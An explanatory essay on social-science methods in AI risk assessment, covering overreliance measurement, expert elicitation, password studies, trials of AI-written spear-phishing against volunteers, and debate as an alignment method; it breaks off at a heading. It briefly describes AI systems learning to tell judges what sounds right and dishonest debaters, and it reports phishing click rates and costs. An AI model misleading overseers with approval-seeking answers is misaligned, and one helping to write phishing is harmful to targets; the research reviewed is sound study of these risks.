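# Social scientists in AI security and risk assessment

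## What social scientists add to an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and severe a harm from an AI system is. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute use these assessments to decide what to test, which safeguards to add and whether to release a model. Most of their evidence comes from technical tests of the system, in which engineers give the model questions or tasks and score its answers.

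Many of the harms depend on what people do with an AI model's answers. Bad medical advice from a chatbot injures a patient only if somebody follows it, and a fraudulent message earns money only if a reader believes it. Psychologists, economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists investigate this behavior through human studies, which collect new data from people by experiment, survey, interview or observation. Computer security has a long record of such work and AI safety has less of one, although in 2019 researchers at OpenAI publicly called for social scientists to join the field.

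### From threat model to decision

Engineers in older safety-critical industries define risk in a way that goes back to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), three engineers in Norway, restate it in *The Missing Variable* as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

In each triplet, sᵢ is a scenario in which something goes wrong, fᵢ is its likelihood and cᵢ is the harm that would follow. Assessing a risk means identifying the scenarios and estimating the likelihood and harm of each.

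An AI risk assessment usually starts with a threat model, a structured account of how a harm could come about, including who would cause it, what they lack today, and what the model would supply. Assessors then run a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do, usually without human participants. They often combine this with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. Next, they consider safeguards, such as filters on the model's output or checks on who may open an account, and estimate the remaining risk. Finally, somebody decides whether that risk is acceptable. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, commit to much the same sequence. They identify risks, analyse each one, determine whether it is acceptable and, if not, add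 safeguards and assess it again.

Companies publish safety frameworks, which are rules for the dangerous capabilities they track and for what they do when a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the rules take an if-then form. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the company tightens security and monitors use in real time. According to passages reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI staff compile the planned safeguards into a report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. The group considers the threat model and, "where needed, advice of internal or external experts". That advice could include a psychologist's finding, but the wording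 doesn't require anyone to seek one.

### Where people enter the chain

Some people appear in the threat model as would-be attackers. The relevant measure for them is uplift, the difference between what they can do with AI and without it on the same task. A capability evaluation can show that a model accurately describes the steps of a laboratory procedure, but not that a beginner who reads those steps will be able to carry them out, so some researchers now run uplift trials with novices. Other people are targets, such as a voter exposed to a chatbot designed to persuade them or an employee who opens a forged invoice. Far more people are ordinary users, who may come to harm without any attacker because they act on a wrong answer or grow attached to the AI.

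People also serve as overseers, and risk assessments often count them as a safeguard. Flehmig and colleagues describe a system for loading liquid hydrogen in which an AI model predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, and control room operators decide whether to act. If the model is highly reliable and the operators are untrained and inattentive, they can develop automation complacency and stop checking its predictions. Testing the model's predictions would not reveal this problem, and good results might even be misleading, since complacency grows with reliability.

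Flehmig and colleagues searched standards, textbooks and research papers for a risk formula with an explicit term for the interaction of people, technology and organisations. They found none. The nearest candidate came from a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum runs over hazards h, and P(h) is the probability of each. Technical tests bear mainly on the first two factors. Exposure and vulnerability depend heavily on the people in harm's way, and somebody has to measure them. Flehmig and colleagues propose combining the whole set of triplets with a "socio-technical alignment" factor between 0 and 2. (Sociotechnical means treating a technology and the people and institutions that use it as one system.) The factor is below 1 where operators, technology and organisation fit together well and above 1 where they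 do not. This remedy is weaker than their diagnosis, because they illustrate the factor on two designs of the hydrogen system without measuring it in either, and because a single number for the whole system hides which scenarios good training makes safer. The likelihoods and consequences in the ordinary triplets already depend on human behaviour, so an assessor without data on behaviour has to guess at both.

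Bengio and colleagues call the same weakness in testing the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Human studies can narrow that gap if they measure the right thing.

### Measuring the right thing: overreliance as an example

Risk assessments often refer to concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as "manipulation" and "reliance". Social scientists have worked for decades on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. They have had to because their own subjects, such as ideology and democracy, are equally abstract and disputed.

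In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, apply to AI a measurement procedure adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The procedure has four levels: a broad concept with all its competing meanings, a precise definition that names observable signs, an instrument that records those signs, and the scores obtained by applying it. The researcher works through the levels in order, then questions the scores and, if necessary, revises the definition or the instrument.

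Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. Two widely used tests for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on paid online workers who had only a loose definition and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Defining the concept separately also lets outsiders object before anyone writes code. In one of the paper's examples, people with disabilities might point out that a list of demeaning phrases leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational". The paper argues for this procedure but contains no experiment showing that following it improves evaluations.

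Members of the public consulted for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) wanted to avoid overreliance on AI advice, and the organisation recommended that developers create evaluations for it. The broad concept covers lawyers who filed a court brief with six invented citations, a doctor whose diagnostic skill declines, and a user who prefers a chatbot's company to that of friends. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from trust and overdependence. Trust is a state of mind, overdependence is a long-run habit of letting the machine replace one's own judgement, and overreliance is something a person does on a particular occasion, usually without meaning to.

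*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines reliance errors precisely enough to count them. A user over-relies by accepting incorrect AI advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. Both errors matter because someone who ignores the AI altogether never over-relies on it but also gets no help from it.

The usual method comes from older research on how people take advice from one another. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 participants each receive one piece of wrong advice and 62 end up giving the AI's wrong answer. Overreliance measured by simple agreement is 62%. But 25 of the 62 had given that same wrong answer before they saw any advice. Of the 75 who started out disagreeing with the AI, 37 changed their answer to match it, so the "switch fraction" is 37 out of 75, or 49%. Both scores come from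 the same participants, and a report could call either one overreliance. For numerical answers, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the AI's answer as a share of the distance between that answer and their first guess. Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75.

The next step is to question whether the scores are valid. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, and several apply directly. The scores should agree with other sound measures of the same thing (convergent validity). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, recorded both how much participants relied on the AI and how much they felt they did, and predicted that the two would rise and fall together. The scores should differ from measures of something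 else, such as ignorance of the topic (discriminant validity). They should also predict related behaviour outside the test, such as whether people check sources (predictive validity).

Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that the older instruments work for chatbots. A chatbot may argue for both options, or get the facts right and the logic wrong, and its influence builds up over many turns, with no single moment when the user accepts its advice. They propose tracking how much of the AI's text ends up in the user's final draft and putting deliberate errors in answers to see who notices. They also propose judging reliance by outcomes, so that a user who relies on the model and fails to reach the goal counts as over-relying. But this would also count sensible people who follow good advice and fail through bad luck.

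### Ways of collecting the evidence

Once researchers have an instrument, they still have to choose whom to study and how. The strongest method for showing that one thing causes another is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which randomly assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group so that researchers can attribute the difference in outcomes to the treatment. An uplift trial is an RCT that randomly assigns novices to work with or without the AI model.

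An invented trial shows how to read the result. Researchers recruit 800 people who have each answered a question correctly, then show everyone wrong advice from an AI. For a random 400 the AI also states how unsure it is. In the comparison group 200 of 400 people switch to the wrong answer (50%), and in the treatment group 160 of 400 do (40%). The treatment effect is the difference, a fall of 10 percentage points. Chance alone would make this figure wobble from one trial to the next, and the standard error gives the size of the wobble:

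√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from a fall of 16.9 points to a fall of 3.1. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole difference.

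With 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the standard error doubles and the interval widens to include zero, running from a fall of 23.7 points to a rise of 3.7. It would be a mistake to report that the statement of uncertainty "has no effect", because the data fit a large benefit about as well as they fit no effect. This matters in risk assessment because an assessor who wants to rule out a harm has to look at the worst end of the interval, and the interval from a small trial is usually too wide to rule out much.

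The interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't show whether switching answers is a good measure of overreliance, or how far the result holds for other people, places and conditions (its external validity). Online volunteers answering trivia may behave quite differently from nurses at the end of a night shift. Wallach and colleagues argue that how well a measurement generalizes depends on which population researchers choose and how they sample from it, and that researchers must check validity again whenever they move an instrument to a new setting.

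Surveys and interviews suit questions that experiments cannot answer, such as what people worry about or how they do their work. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) examines how programmers who build products on other companies' models handle safety problems. It draws on interviews with 16 of these programmers, a survey of 86 practitioners and an analysis of 874 recorded AI incidents. Interviews reveal problems that the researchers had not thought to ask about, the survey gives some idea of how common those problems are, and the incident records are a check on what people say about themselves.

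Fieldwork and usage data provide evidence from everyday use of AI. An observer on a hospital ward can see whether doctors read an AI's explanation or scroll past it, which the doctors themselves may not remember. Records can provide some of the same evidence at a larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They counted a case as overreliance only if all three models agreed, and one of the researchers checked the labels. Reported cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and overreliance accounted for a sustained share of all incidents. This is decent evidence that the harm occurs, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures went unreported. The researchers also defined overreliance more broadly than laboratory studies do, as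 reliance without adequate checking, so their count and an experimental score don't measure quite the same thing.

### Asking experts in rounds: the Delphi study

When a harm has not happened yet, assessors have no participants to observe, so they use structured expert elicitation, which collects specialists' judgements under fixed rules. The best-known form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity keeps well-known or forceful experts from dominating the group's judgement.

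Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In the first round, in September 2025, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, skipping those outside their competence. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it, and could add their reasons.

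In October the researchers sent the experts charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons for them, with names removed, and let them revise their answers. They did the same in November with October's results. In all, 214 people (79%) completed the three rounds. For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers declared consensus only where at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They set no such rule for severity, because forcing agreement on a spread of probabilities would hide the uncertainty they had asked for. In the later rounds, the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest choice. Stable ratings are therefore weaker evidence of settled opinion than they seem.

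On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nothing changes. With pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), and fell to about 12% with precautions. Unlike the interval in the invented trial, this one describes how far the panel's average might move with a different draw of similar experts. The true chance of a catastrophe could lie well outside it if the experts share a bias, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief. They note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

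How experts are asked about a risk can change its ranking considerably. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came 20th of 24 on the severity scale, but eighth when the researchers asked every expert to name three top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about harms that the scale does not capture well. A company that took its priorities from the severity ranking would hardly study overreliance. The experts also judged users and the general public the most vulnerable groups across nearly all the risks, which is a reason to collect data from those groups directly. A Delphi study cannot do that, because its participants are experts rather than the people at risk.

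### When a human study has changed an assessment

A good study may not affect any decision. An assessment has changed when there is a recorded change in the harms assessors test for, an estimate, a threshold, or a decision about safeguards or release. A citation in a literature review or a company's statement that it takes a topic seriously does not count as a change.

The same two questions therefore apply to every case, from password research to biology trials with novices. What record shows that the assessment changed? Does it attribute the change to the human study, or did the change merely come afterward? Suppose a university team publishes an experiment on chatbot persuasion in March and a company adds persuasion to its safety framework in September. The experiment may have influenced the company, but a new regulation, a newspaper scandal or a decision the company made the previous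 winter would fit the timing equally well. The case for influence is far stronger if the company names the experiment as its reason or adopts its measure and numbers.

Useful records include successive versions of a safety framework and the system cards in which developers report test results for a new model. Signatories of the EU Code must attach a changelog to every framework update, with a version number, the date, and how and why they changed it. These changelogs are close to ideal for tracing influence, but while signatories must give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted framework, outsiders may see less. Bengio and colleagues report that even policymakers have limited information about how developers test and monitor their models. Employees also read research that they never cite. The test will therefore miss some influence, and the lack of a credit does not show that the research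 had none.

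## Passwords and phishing: studying the users of computer systems

Computer security researchers began studying users about twenty years before OpenAI's researchers called for social scientists in AI safety. Two of the best-known early studies appeared in 1999. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, at University College London (UCL), asked office workers what they did with their passwords. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, watched people try to send an encrypted email. In both cases, technically sound protection failed because of what it required of its users.

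### Why office workers wrote their passwords down

Adams and Sasse titled their paper *Users Are Not the Enemy* because security departments at the time tended to regard users as careless. According to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by UCL's security researchers, the study was requested by accountants at the telephone company BT, where the help desk costs of password problems were tripling every year. Adams and Sasse collected 139 answers to an online questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. They analysed the answers with grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build an explanation from what participants tell them instead of starting with a hypothesis.

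Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote passwords down in some form. Half used sets of related passwords, and many users just raised a number at the end each time they had to change their password. Most users had understandable reasons. Some had so many passwords, or had to change them so often, that they couldn't remember them. Others had never learned how attackers work. One employee thought his wife's maiden name was safe because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, but cracking programs try names and dictionary words first. Employees at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, looked after their own passwords very well.

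The technology company acted on the results. It installed a program that tried to crack employees' passwords and sent advice to anyone whose password it cracked. It also decided to give people with many passwords a single login, a decision Adams and Sasse attribute to their finding that employees confused user names with passwords and tried to keep both secret. The evidence that their research led to this change comes from the researchers themselves and covers only one company.

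### Twelve people and an encryption program

Whitten and Tygar chose PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email, because its makers advertised it as accessible to novices. Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and a secret private key, which is needed to decrypt them. To send an encrypted message to five colleagues, a user therefore needs all five of their public keys.

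The researchers first worked through the program, noting where a beginner would probably go wrong. Then they tested it on 12 experienced email users, none of whom could explain the difference between the two kinds of key. Each participant played a volunteer in a political campaign who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five teammates, while a researcher answered emails in the teammates' names. The story gave participants a reason to care about security, which is rarely people's main purpose in using a computer. But the written task asked for a signed and encrypted message. That made the test easier than real life, where people have to think of encryption for themselves.

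After 90 minutes, four of the 12 had succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted messages using only their own public keys, so the teammates could not read them.

With 12 participants, the 95% confidence interval around a success rate of one third runs from about 10% to 65%, so the study is weak evidence of what share of the public could use PGP. It is much better evidence of why people fail. Seven participants separately made the same mistake, probably because they misunderstood what a public key is for. Whitten and Tygar had already noticed that the program's pictures of keys and locks encouraged this misunderstanding, because an ordinary door key both locks and unlocks.

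The day after Whitten presented the result at a conference, Wheeler emailed the numbers to developers of open-source encryption software (*PGP User Interface work at CMU*, 1999). The email shows that the developers had the chance to learn from the study, but not that they redesigned anything.

### The end of forced password changes

Adams and Sasse's finding about numbers that go up by one cast doubt on a very old rule that users must replace their passwords every few months. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, traced the rule to 1970s military mainframes that had no network connection, according to Bentham's Gaze. The rule is meant to lock out a thief who has stolen a password, but it only works if the thief can't guess the new password from the old one. Apparently nobody had measured this before *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter,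 2010).

The three computer scientists worked at the University of North Carolina, which made its staff and students change their passwords every three months. The university gave them 51,141 passwords in scrambled form from 10,374 closed accounts, without the owners' names, and they managed to unscramble 31,075. For each of 7,752 accounts they took one old password and tried to reach a later one through small changes, such as turning a 1 into a 2 or moving the digits to the front. Write σ for the old password, π for the later one, and T(σ) for everything that a list of 534 such changes can make out of σ in up to three steps. They wanted to know

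P(π ∈ T(σ))

which is the share of accounts where the later password is among the results. One step was enough in 25% of accounts, two steps in 37% and three in 41%. A single processor needed less than three seconds on average for each password it broke. An attacker who has to enter guesses on a login page gets only a few tries before the account locks. Even so, a shorter list of changes broke 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses each on average.

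Choosing a strong password did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into fifths by password strength, and the three-step search broke 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next and 40% of the strongest. They suggest that people who have put effort into inventing one good password are reluctant to do it again, but say that this needs more testing.

The 41% is probably too high for the university as a whole, because the researchers could only use accounts in which they had already cracked a password. If every account they left out had resisted the attack, the figure would fall to about 31%, which is still a poor result for a rule meant to lock thieves out. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without forced changes, so they couldn't check Adams and Sasse's other suspicion, that the rule makes people choose weaker passwords. They concluded that it might be best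 to drop expiry and perhaps ask users for one much stronger password instead.

British official guidance advised against routine password expiry in 2015. Emma W explained the decision in October 2016 in *The problems with forcing regular password expiry*, on behalf of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's security advisers. People who have to change a password usually choose something similar to the old one, and attackers exploit that. They are also more likely to write the new one down, to have used it elsewhere, or to forget it and get locked out. Emma W argued that frequent changes therefore make organisations more vulnerable overall, and recommended monitoring instead, such as showing users their last login attempt so they can report it if they didn't make it. UKAuthority reports that the NCSC still sees a case for changing a password when there are signs of a break-in,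 and that it cannot force anyone to follow its advice.

These reasons match the research closely. Adams and Sasse had reported sixteen years earlier that users wrote passwords down and made only small changes to them, and Zhang and colleagues had measured how often an attacker can work out the new password from the old. Emma W names no study. The change in advice is on record, and the research very plausibly influenced it, particularly as she led "people-centred security" in a group that the NCSC called sociotechnical.

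In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology reached the same position in its guideline SP 800-63B. The 2017 edition said that services "should not" require periodic password changes, and the 2025 revision replaced "should not" with "shall not".

Sasse's university, UCL, tried a compromise that kept password expiry but let stronger passwords last longer. A password with 50 bits of entropy (a measure of unpredictability; each extra bit doubles the guesses an attacker needs) lasted 100 days, and one with 120 bits lasted 350. Becker, Parkin and Sasse, in *Stronger Password, Longer Lifetime*, found that people chose stronger passwords and were still moving toward longer lifetimes after 16 months. They also needed more password resets, the same expense that had worried BT's accountants.

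### Sending AI-written phishing emails to volunteers

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as somebody trustworthy to get the reader to click a link or hand over information. Spear phishing is tailored to one person, and it used to be expensive because somebody had to research each target. To test whether AI-written spear phishing works, researchers have to send it to people.

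Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, has tested phishing emails on recipients in several trials. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had 112 participants and compared emails by OpenAI's GPT-4 with emails that people had written according to expert guidelines. Click rates reached 44% for the AI's emails and 79% for the human ones, according to the review of earlier work in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026).

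A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people with flyers and emails around universities, offering a $5 gift card or a donation, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the control group, which received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and touched up. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the same click rates in a journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

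Each group had only about 25 people, but the automated emails still clearly beat the ordinary scam, by 42 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 20 to 65). Compared with the human experts' emails, the interval for the automated ones runs from about 28 points worse to 27 points better. Heiding and colleagues describe the AI as performing "on par" with experts, but their data would also fit a large advantage for either side.

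The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the AI tailored every email to its recipient while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. The experts might well have done better with 25 separate emails, although writing them would have taken much longer.

Trials like this need some deception, because people who expect a phishing email will look for one. Heiding and colleagues told participants that they would receive targeted marketing emails, but not that the researchers would record their clicks. A university ethics board reviewed the plan beforehand, and participants got a full explanation afterwards. The researchers withheld the final instructions they gave the AI from the paper.

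### Older volunteers and the Reuters test

In 2025 Heiding and the news agency Reuters repeated the exercise with older people, who lose a lot of money to fraud. According to the Reuters report, which ran in the insurance publication Carrier Management (2025), the 108 unpaid volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They agreed to receive several emails as part of a "behavioral study on emails", which a Harvard ethics committee approved. Reporters had five chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the study and asked a few questions.

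About 11% of the volunteers clicked, which shows that emails from widely available chatbots can fool some older people when somebody selects the most convincing ones, as a criminal would. The test can't show uplift because no group received human-written emails. It also can't rank the chatbots, which the researchers hadn't designed it to do.

The report presents the 11% alongside a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose corporate clients sent their employees millions of test emails in a year and found that 5.8% succeeded. The two figures don't show that AI doubles the danger or that older people are twice as gullible, because the Proofpoint figure is a share of emails and the Reuters figure is a share of people, each of whom received several emails. If every volunteer had received three emails and nobody had clicked twice, fewer than 4% of the emails would have worked.

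### A trial with 7,741 recipients

Czybik and colleagues ran the first trial large enough to compare the types of email fairly precisely. They built it into a university's phishing awareness training, with the agreement of its data protection office, security team and administration. The 7,741 recipients had taken security training and knew they were in a study, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work.

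Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 3.9%, and it made little difference whether a person or an AI model had written them. The click rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand.

According to the preprint, AI personalisation achieved 2.74 times the click rate of traditional methods. BIFOLD's announcement gives 2.4 times, and the rounded percentages give about 2.6. Any of these is a substantial effect. The researchers used only modest models that run on local computers and made no great effort to optimise the emails, so they expect real attackers to do better. Recipients with a low to medium amount of personal information online clicked most.

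These results seem to contradict Heiding's 2024 trial, in which AI and experts tied. Heiding and colleagues used stronger models, had experts write a single email for everyone, and tested groups so small that chance could have hidden a real gap. Any of these could have contributed to the difference. The newer trial is the better guide to how careful human work compares with cheap automation at one university, but it doesn't show how well the best current models would do.

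For a risk assessment, though, the money and time each email takes may matter more than the gap in skill. Personalising an email with AI cost Czybik and colleagues about $0.03. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing it by hand and needed about 34 minutes per target. Combined very roughly, the two studies suggest that an attacker with 1,000 targets could get 100 clicks for $30 with AI, or 242 clicks for 567 hours of work by hand. This leaves out the time needed to build the system, which Heiding and colleagues put at about 260 hours, but an attacker has to build it only once. AI helps criminals mostly by letting them target more people.

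Click rates also vary a great deal from place to place. In their review, Czybik and colleagues mention a trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients in organisations of different sizes. AI-written emails without personalisation got click rates above 30%, especially in smaller companies. That is three times the rate for personalised emails at the university. An assessor would be wrong to apply a single percentage from any of these trials to the whole population.

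According to the code's repository entry, also titled *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2025), the group shares the code only with official security institutions and academic collaborators, who must go through an ethical review and sign confidentiality agreements.

### From clicks to money

A click is a good measure of whether a phishing message got somebody to take the first step, but the victim loses money only if they then enter a password or card number, the criminal uses it, and the payment goes through. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the Reuters test, had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

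Heiding and colleagues tried to bridge this gap with a simple model. The expected revenue from one email is

r = m × p × q

where m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the probability of a click and q is the probability that a click leads to a payment. Their experiment measured p. They took m from an industry estimate of $136. For q they found no credible figure at all, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers, and calculated profits for a low, a middle and a high value. An hour of the attacker's time costs $34.55 in the version below, the average US wage.

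| Assumed q | Revenue per automated email | Profit per hour, automated AI | Profit per hour, human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.44 | −$11.20 | −$33.70 |
| 2.35% | $1.72 | $65.70 | −$31.10 |
| 7.9% | $5.78 | $309.60 | −$22.90 |

The AI does better than the expert in every row, which supports the conclusion that automation makes phishing cheaper. Whether automated phishing pays better than an ordinary job depends entirely on q, which nobody measured. The behavior of people buying shoes is also a doubtful guide to the behavior of phishing victims. Heiding and colleagues say their profit estimates are probably too high because they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they want to study what happens after the click.

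Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI data in the Reuters report. That total covers every kind of online fraud and doesn't show how much involved AI. To estimate how much AI adds to these losses, an assessor would have to link click rates to bank or police records, which none of these trials did.

### What governments and companies did

Official interest in AI phishing came before the larger trials. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the model was useful for drafting phishing emails. One of its testers had used the model to write some aimed at a company's employees. OpenAI responded by training its models to refuse such malicious requests. In October 2024, two months before Heiding's second trial appeared, a White House memorandum called for better evaluations of whether AI models can carry out phishing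 and other cyberattacks. Heiding and colleagues cite the memorandum as a reason for their work.

The clearest change after a trial came from Google. When Reuters told the company that its chatbot Gemini had helped to write a scam email, Google said that it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards, without giving details. The stated cause was a reporter's conversation with the chatbot, a form of red teaming that needed no volunteers. The trial did not test Gemini's emails on the older participants, because the group was too small for a sixth chatbot. Meta and Anthropic replied with general statements about their safeguards and rules, OpenAI declined to comment on the results, and xAI and DeepSeek did not answer. No company mentioned the 11% click rate or a revised estimate of fraud risk in the replies that Reuters printed.

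## The 2019 call for social scientists and the human debate experiments

Research on passwords and phishing studies people as users and targets, but AI safety researchers had another reason to study people. AI developers train their models on human judgements, so a model trained on bad judgements learns the wrong thing. In February 2019, Irving and Askell, a computer scientist and a philosopher then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments on people could show how serious this problem is.

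### From human judgements to experiments

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" starts from alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Nobody can write down everything people want as a set of rules, so developers ask people which of two answers or actions is better, train a model to predict their choices, and then train the AI system to score well according to that model.

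People's answers are often unreliable. Someone judging a medical malpractice claim may not know enough medicine or law, and nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in their head. People also favour their own group and answer differently depending on how a question is worded. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), mentions that judgements of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally".

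An AI system that learns from such answers may learn to produce whatever sounds right to the judge. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the training does not distinguish true answers from answers that people approve of. Irving and Askell expected the problem to get worse as AI improved, since a more capable system can make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Researchers had several ideas for getting better judgements out of people, but they didn't know how these would work in practice, because no theorem describes people's biases and skills. They also couldn't run the full experiment with AI systems, because in 2019 no AI model could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, and much safety research used video games and simple simulated worlds. Irving and Askell proposed that people play the part of the AI systems until the technology was capable enough. They adapted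 the idea from the "Wizard of Oz" technique in software design, in which a hidden person operates a program that seems to be automatic, but in their version the participants would know that a person was playing the AI.

Such an experiment involves no machine learning, but it needs careful design, which most AI safety researchers had no training in. Irving and Askell therefore appealed to psychologists, economists, political scientists and others. OpenAI announced that it would hire social scientists full time, and some of its researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's centre for the behavioural sciences.

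### How debate works

They most wanted to test debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game against each other, much as they train AI to play Go. The hope is that telling a lie is harder than refuting one, so that honesty is the best way to win.

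An example adapted from *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, shows how an inexpert judge can decide a debate. The question is how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest debater correctly answers eight. The dishonest debater says nine, claiming that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater disputes the claim about the numbers up to 10. The dishonest debater now has to defend it, and says that there are three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater disputes the claim about 6 to 10. The judge checks those five numbers, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules against the dishonest debater without counting all the primes up to 20.

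The same narrowing works on much bigger disputes. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 2ⁿ steps. A debater who claims a wrong result must also state the calculation's halfway result, and at least one half must then contain an error. The honest debater picks a half with an error, and the debaters repeat the process on that half. After n rounds, the judge has a single step to check, so a calculation with 1,048,576 steps takes 20 rounds.

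Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A perfect debater always knows which half contains the error. With such debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can get correct answers to any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. "Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

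Debate also needs a good enough judge. Irving and Askell guessed that it would amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A fairly careful judge would notice errors once an honest debater pointed them out, while a prejudiced judge would reward debaters for feeding the prejudice. Debate might therefore make matters worse if the judge's ability is below some threshold, and they didn't know whether most people are above it. They hoped that selection and training could produce "superjudges", just as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals.

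"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" also warned that experiments with human debaters could mislead. In an informal trial of one game, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the one pixel that each player revealed at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also identify the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because a human liar would stumble. An AI system might not, so developers would learn nothing about debates between AI systems from a success of this kind.

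### OpenAI's experiments and the obfuscated argument

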